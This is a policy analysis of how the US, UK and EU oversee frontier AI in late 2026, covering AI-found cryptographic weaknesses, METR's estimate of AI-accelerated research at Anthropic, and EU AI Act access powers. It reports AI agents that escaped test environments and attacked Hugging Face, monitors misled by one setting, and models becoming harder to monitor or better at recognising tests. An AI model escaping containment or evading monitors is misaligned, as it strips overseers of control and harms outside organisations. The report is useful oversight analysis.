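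If two companies search independently, officials who have both sets of findings can use the overlap to estimate roughly how many weaknesses there are to find. For example, suppose one company had found four weaknesses and the other three, with two in common. The standard estimate of the total would be 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6. The companies would have found five between them, so similar models could find about one more. The true number would probably be higher, because similar models tend to find the same easy flaws. The companies haven't published how many weaknesses they found or whether any were the same, so only people with access to the secret details can make this estimate.

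It's also unclear which model versions made the discoveries. A model that was unreleased when the researchers tested it may since have gone on sale. The companies are strengthening safeguards on both their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They would have less reason to strengthen the safeguards on commercial models if they thought only unreleased models could help.

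### The requested pause

By the time of the warning, the companies had apparently stopped some of this research. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), *The Information* first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics. A few days later, *The New York Times* wrote that both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped such work because the NSA wanted them to. On December 6, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused at the NSA's request, and that Google's work had almost stopped in November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

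Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on December 8 that the NSA disputed claims that it had asked for a pause. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". He would have had little reason to say this if the government had asked for nothing.

The NSA is also considering longer-term restrictions, according to Reuters' sources. People in the AI industry might need an American security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would get the first look at any significant findings. Companies might also have to limit how customers can search for weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic say they already do this. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or who would enforce them. A clearance rule would be the strictest American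 limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried, and ultimately failed, to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs.

Seeing findings first would give the NSA time to check them and prepare a defence. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it may be tempted to use a new weakness before helping anyone fix it. Outsiders could not tell how long it had waited or why.

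The best argument for a pause is that spies can't steal an attack nobody has developed. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, VandeHei reported. But the companies cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that independent experts and big companies also insist that research controls would damage national security.

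Whether a pause helps depends largely on how long it lasts. One of Reuters' sources said that it had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead, while replacing the world's cryptography will take years. A pause could still help if Chinese developers need stolen results to make quick progress, but two American companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a capable developer doesn't need to copy anyone. Keeping known weaknesses secret while people switch algorithms is easier to justify than stopping the search for others.

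A pause could also leave officials knowing less about new models. The companies say they test models' cryptographic ability before release, and those tests produced the discoveries. It isn't clear whether the pause covers such tests. If it does, a company could release its next model without anyone in government or at the company knowing how much better it had become at breaking codes.

The clearance proposal would be a particular problem for allies. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work because the government would classify it. Britain already needs American consent to test new models early. Under the proposal, it might learn about AI code-breaking only when the NSA chose to share information.

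### What Britain could confirm

On December 3, Whitehouse told journalists, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, whose cryptographers could check a proof. His firm wording suggests they had done so, but he didn't explain how they reached their conclusion. He said that questions about who made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA".

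| Claim | Could Britain check it without the models? |
|---|---|
| The weakness is real | Yes, with the mathematics or a convincing demonstration |
| The post-quantum standards do not share it | Largely, with the mathematics |
| The discovery is new | Only by comparing it with published work and secret work known to Britain |
| There is no immediate threat | For the known attack, yes; for an improved one, no |
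| AI models played a large part in finding it | No |
| The models could soon find more | No |

The claim that the discovery is new is hard to verify, because a foreign agency could have found the same weakness years ago and kept it secret.

Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, and said that people "should not worry about their bank account security". If the NCSC had the mathematics, it could estimate what the known attack would cost and judge who could afford it. But this reassurance holds only until someone finds a much faster attack, and the NCSC couldn't predict when that might happen without knowing what the models can do.

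On the same day, the Prime Minister's office said it agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). This is weak evidence that the NSA was right, because Britain learned of the discovery from the Americans. If the NCSC checked the mathematics, its agreement is good evidence that the weakness exists, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI will find other weaknesses.

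Britain could still act sensibly on what it knew, because it was already planning to replace the vulnerable algorithms. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that nobody should now treat these dates as optional, and that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic.

Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They know the most about the models and are paying for the faster switch, so their haste is some evidence that they expect attacks to improve. But they are also obvious targets for spies and can replace their software more easily than a hospital or power company can. The NCSC could better judge whether 2030 is soon enough if it could test the models itself.

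## What Britain's institute told the Prime Minister in November 2026

On November 29, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about how companies are using AI to improve AI. AISI had been testing unreleased models for more than two years, but it mostly depends on companies to learn about their internal research. The NCSC had a similar difficulty with a narrower question a few days later, when it had to judge the cryptography findings without the models.

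Burnham had AISI publish the text the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They made four main claims: companies now use AI to build their next models, which seems to be speeding up development; how far this will go is highly uncertain; current safety techniques have significant limitations; and, on the current course, AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

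### How much of the research AI does

Companies' own statements support the claim that they use AI to build AI. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary on the letter, lists some of their figures. OpenAI says its average researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of AI agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents finish nearly half of their longer research tasks without human help. Anthropic says AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

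These numbers measure activity more than progress. Six days of agents' work could include four days of experiments that a good researcher would not have run. AISI can test whether a model can do research tasks, but this won't show how much research the company hands over to the model or whether the results are useful.

Asking the company's staff doesn't help much. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

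A company may want investors to think AI is transforming its research, but regulators to think the change is still modest. Outsiders therefore can't assume the figures are too high.

AISI does have some evidence that doesn't depend on what companies say. According to Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026), the letter cites AISI's measurements showing that growth in models' hacking ability was accelerating. We would expect this trend if AI were speeding up research, but more computing power or more training on hacking could also have produced it.

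### Why tests of finished models miss a change of pace

Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some test until the end of December, and 20 points a year after that. Officials test one model finished at the end of September and another finished at the end of March. The newer model scores 7.5 points higher, because scores rose 2.5 points in the first three months and 5 points in the next three. The officials would calculate a pace of 15 points a year, when the pace is already 20.

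They might not even notice that much. If each score has a standard error of two points, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.8, so the officials couldn't reliably distinguish a gain of 7.5 points from the 5 points expected at the old pace. They would also get their results late if the company used the model internally for a few months before sharing it.

Something like this seems to have happened with Anthropic's models. Scores from recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal scores make that hard to believe.

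Even if officials correctly measured how fast a company's models were improving, they would not know the cause. The pace may have increased because the company bought more chips, hired more people or found better data. To separate these causes from the effect of using AI, officials would need the company's records of computing, staffing and AI use.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR got many of these records. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

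The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It compared the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before:

| Method | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
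| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the old pace, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

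Anthropic said in September that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace. METR's estimate doesn't quite contradict this, because METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI. But METR could not have produced the estimate from the ten business days it had with Claude Opus 5.5 that month. Even during its 11 weeks at the company, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so it had to rely partly on scores that Anthropic supplied.

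### The redacted evidence

The public has seen much less of the evidence than METR did. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe which kinds of evidence were missing. According to Mowshowitz, one redaction covered the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to largely trust METR's statement that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

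Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27 and asked for the full report. He was right that Anthropic had removed evidence, which the company does not dispute. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. Anthropic would not give it to the committee either. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, but wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions.

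Byrne (2026) replied the same day with his own letter on *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but not for refusing to show it to a parliamentary committee in private. This seems right. There is good reason not to publish a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research, since it could help competitors do the same. Every extra reader also adds some risk of a leak, but Anthropic had already trusted METR with the material. It isn't publicly known whether AISI has read the full version.

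Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, shows how much a private version can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions said about the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

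The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An official with only the public version would have had little basis for that second judgment.

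### How far the automation might go

De Zoete and Burnikell were most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no human involvement. They wrote that this "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But AISI's *Technical primer*, which accompanied the letter, notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

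Anthropic's figures show why forecasting is difficult. The share of research led by AI rose from about 1% to 26% in several months. If it rises by another 25 percentage points over the next period of the same length, it will reach 51%. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve, as the adoption of new technology often does, it will reach about 92%. Both forecasts fit the two figures, but both could be too high if the remaining work is the hardest to automate.

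People with much better information than the public have been wrong about how much acceleration to expect. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. AISI couldn't have removed this uncertainty by testing more models, and it was right to tell the Prime Minister so.

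### Whether control can keep up

AISI could rely much more on its own work for the claim about safety techniques. It has repeatedly broken developers' safeguards and found signs that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Nobody can test a safeguard on a model that doesn't exist yet, and success with today's models is weak evidence if later ones are better at recognising tests.

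The amount of work AI does inside companies makes this worse. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. People can't read everything so many agents do, so the company has to use automated monitors. METR found in March that a single setting could mislead one of these monitors.

The claim that AI capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them" is a judgment based on the other claims, and no test supports it directly. Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that De Zoete and Burnikell introduced it with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". It is worth taking seriously because tests take time. If development becomes twice as fast, a four-week test leaves officials as far behind as an eight-week test did before. The two directors concluded that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available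 once it is already under way".

Some observers consider the situation much worse than the phrase "potentially significant consequences for harm" in AISI's letter suggests. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away, and that it would probably kill everyone if it came that quickly. He also listed ways this forecast could fail, including bottlenecks, wrong estimates and a decision by the companies to stop.

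One could also argue that the letter is too alarming. Someone who put more trust in METR's 1.4-times estimate than in its main one could reasonably conclude that AI gives a modest speed-up on tasks that suit it unusually well. Lorica reports these weaknesses but still considers the central finding significant.

The evidence supports the letter's cautious wording, but that wording is hard to prove wrong, because AISI can point out that it was uncertain if progress slows next year. The letter would have been more useful to the Prime Minister if it had given rough probabilities and the observations that would raise or lower them.

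Burnham sounded more certain than his advisers. On November 30 he told the Liaison Committee, made up of MPs who chair other Commons committees, that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", though he also quoted AISI's statement of uncertainty and said it was not "all doom". He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Such a rise is a good reason to improve cyber defences, but it is not evidence that AI will soon build its own successors.

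### Guardrails, money and a missing law

Burnham wants international agreement on four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
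- AI is a force for good, built for uses such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on independent experts matters most for internal research. To check how fast a company is automating its work, experts would need to be inside the company, or at least see the kind of records METR saw. The government's statement doesn't call for such access. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help in evaluating their models, which would be useful but would leave most of their research hidden from outsiders.

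AISI could make a fairly cheap improvement by testing each company's best internal model every three months, whether or not the company planned to release it. Officials would then get up-to-date measurements from tests that the companies had not chosen. They would still need figures on computing and staffing to judge how much of any acceleration came from AI.

The Budget provided another £500 million, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. This money has to cover frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the statement gives no figure for testing. More money will help AISI hire experts and pay for long tests, but it doesn't give AISI the power to make a company open its records.

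Burnham plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. G20 leaders don't meet in Britain until November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

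Much of that pressure comes from Byrne's committee. Its inquiry opened on October 13 with evidence from employees who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. Representatives of four developers then responded, and AISI appeared after them, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its findings on November 18, eleven days before AISI wrote to Burnham.

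The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Britain has no legal power to demand access to models, no independent verification of safety claims and no power to halt deployment. The MPs also found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They called for targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

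Officials with a right to test models before release would still not learn much about how quickly a company was improving its next one. The committee separately listed weak controls on training and on the use of models inside companies, and a law covering these could help more. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the MPs acknowledge that these companies are beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

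Anthropic may itself want some legislation. White's letter mentions that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. To enforce one, officials would need a reliable way to measure a company's speed, and even after 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR could only estimate that the company was moving at between 1.3 and 3 times its old pace.

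## The European Union: a legal power to evaluate models

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to order the developer of a general-purpose model to give it access, and to fine a developer that refuses. British MPs found that their own government lacks this power. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used it on any model. The Commission had sent companies written questions and was still reading the answers.

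### Four powers and what triggers them

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The heaviest duties concern models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. Their developers must assess and reduce that risk. *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, set out what officials can do:

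| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | It needs them to check compliance, or its scientific panel gives good reasons for asking |
| Evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, including source code | The information it received was insufficient to check compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Require safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; before requiring steps to reduce a systemic risk, it also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
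| Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave misleading information or refused access |

Officials who suspect a systemic risk can test a company's model without showing that its paperwork fell short, but they must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand steps to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it can have a model withdrawn. The Commission would probably want test results before a withdrawal anyway, since the developer could challenge the decision in court.

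The 3% limit on fines applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for incorrect or incomplete answers, so those answers are better evidence than a voluntary briefing.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, officials can ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state as they use it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, which should prevent safeguards from repeatedly interrupting a capability test. Officials can also have the developer switch off its logging so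 that it can't see what they asked. Neither AISI nor CAISI has published an agreement that provides for this much access.

In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

### Whether the power reaches an unreleased model

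The Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service, in the wording reproduced by ETO AGORA. This exemption covers commercial development as well as academic work, according to the Act's preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, a snapshot of a model due for release next month is therefore not yet legally a general-purpose model, and the Commission's power to evaluate such models does not cover it.

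The best reply comes from Pistillo (2025), who argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, that the exemption ends when a company starts using a model internally. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A model that writes code for the company's engineers is part of an AI system because it has tools and permissions around it. Under the Act's preamble, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market.

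The preamble makes an exception for purely internal uses that don't affect anyone's rights. But ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also says the exception doesn't apply to them.

A company might reply that it uses the model only for scientific research, which has its own exemption. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because it covers only models that a company develops and puts into service solely for that purpose. A model that the company also plans to sell, or one built to improve its products, would not qualify.

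The definition of putting into service refers to own use "in the Union", which weakens Pistillo's argument. If only engineers in California use a model, it is hard to see how the company has put it into service in Europe. Pistillo suggests that the Act may also apply when people in Europe use a system's output. That might cover a model whose code ends up in a European product, but it would be a bold reading.

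If Pistillo is right, the Commission could demand access during the weeks or months when only a company's staff have a model. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. But even his reading doesn't cover the stage before any internal use, when a developer is still training a model and testing snapshots. AISI and CAISI have often had access to models at that stage because the companies agreed to share them.

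The Commission has much clearer legal authority once a model is on the market, and it can then ask what happened before release. The European code of practice requires its signatories to assess risks over a model's whole life, including development before release. They must also report how they have used the model to develop or oversee other models, and what techniques they plan to use to develop it further over the next six months. The Commission can demand this kind of information, whereas AISI had to rely largely on companies' goodwill for it when advising the Prime Minister. But the reports are still the companies' own descriptions of their work.

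### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By mid-October it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had attacked Hugging Face and three other organisations during tests, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

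The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

In November the Commission asked for more details: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also had to ask the developers about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem AISI had investigated in its own pre-release tests.

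Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU.

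The comparison is a good argument for having a law about escapes, but a weaker argument that this law covers them. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to someone, and OpenAI did not supply Hugging Face with the agent that attacked it.

The Commission may be better able to argue that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, a possibility Bloomberg reported on December 4, as relayed in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. If a company later sold the same model in Europe, the Commission could argue that the company's duty to assess the model's risks had already applied during development. This would be much harder to argue about a model that never left the company. The exemption also covers only testing before a model reaches the market, so it would not protect a test of a model already on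 sale.

Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations of both companies to open in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had sent requests for information and were "currently assessing" the replies. Nobody has found that either company broke the Act. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it, so judges may ultimately decide how far the exemption goes.

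If the Commission finds the replies insufficient, it can order an evaluation of the model without opening a formal investigation. Officials could then put the OpenAI model back into a copy of its test environment and change one condition at a time, much as AISI did with Claude Mythos 5. This would go further than the visit by METR and Redwood Research, who could not query the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it never sold, and whether officials could run the test would then depend on how the dispute over the exemption was settled.

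### What the AI Office has seen, and who would do the testing

There is no public evidence that the AI Office has tested a frontier model before its release. The clearest offer of early access to an EU body was to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission. Anthropic offered ENISA its Mythos model before the Commission's new powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It isn't clear whether ENISA tested the model, which version it was offered or what, if anything, it passed on to the AI Office.

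According to the article's title, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, less than half the size of AISI's technical staff. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people, so the AI Office would need 12 or 13 to do the same at five companies at once. That is nearly a third of its safety staff, and the rest would still have to read companies' reports, answer their lawyers and run ordinary model tests.

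The Commission can also appoint outside experts to test models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 experts on June 1. The panel can prompt an evaluation by alerting the AI Office to a systemic risk, and the Commission can appoint panel members directly as testers. Most of them work in academia and serve on the panel for two years alongside their jobs. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control, and met in person for the first time on November 23.

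Private testing groups have more recent experience with frontier models, but much of it comes from working with the developers. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must take into account any contract the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A developer could reasonably object if the Commission ignored an expert's contract with a competitor. The rule need not exclude Apollo or METR, but it counts against many of the people who know these models best.

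The AI Office is still working out its methods. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the office asked experts for help with "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, apparently the kind of work that METR began doing inside a company in March. Asking for help before sending evaluators is sensible, but it suggests that the office is not yet ready to use all the access the law allows.

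Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, joined by two other members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

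### Legal rights and voluntary sharing

Voluntary access has been much faster. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack inside OpenAI in July and August, whereas the Commission was still assessing written replies in December. Between the first requests in late August and Bloomberg's report, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. An evaluation that began with a letter about Fable 5.1 might well have ended after Fable 5.2 was on sale.

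Some of this delay comes from protections that a regulator should have to respect. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company's outside lawyers and experts can examine the evidence. Officials who only want to advise a developer on its safeguards can skip these steps, as AISI and CAISI did with OpenAI in 2025.

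Companies also have reason to be guarded with a regulator. If a company's engineers suspect a weakness in their monitoring, they can ask AISI to attack the system, but showing the weakness to the AI Office could start a case against the company. The threat of a fine makes it riskier to give false answers, but it may also lead companies to disclose less in their honest ones.

On the other hand, a developer can't end an EU evaluation because it dislikes the early results. The Commission can choose when to test a released model and can test it again later, so it could get independent results even if the developer had stopped inviting outsiders. AISI had no such right when it lost its early access in September.

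American controls could still prevent the Commission from evaluating a model. A directive like the one against Anthropic in June would bar the Commission's testers, and European law would not exempt the company from that directive.

A developer could also try to avoid the Commission by keeping its strongest model out of Europe. This would not necessarily have worked for Mythos 5.1, because the public Fable 5.1 had the same weights. If Anthropic sold Fable in Europe, the Commission could probably have demanded access to those weights without Fable's safeguards, though only after Fable's release, because the Act gives it power over the model and not just the product.

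The Commission may get some answers without a formal demand. Virkkunen said the August requests went to only some developers because officials had already been in close dialogue with others, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Those other companies may have cooperated partly to avoid a formal request. The Commission has not publicly identified them or said whether they showed officials a model.
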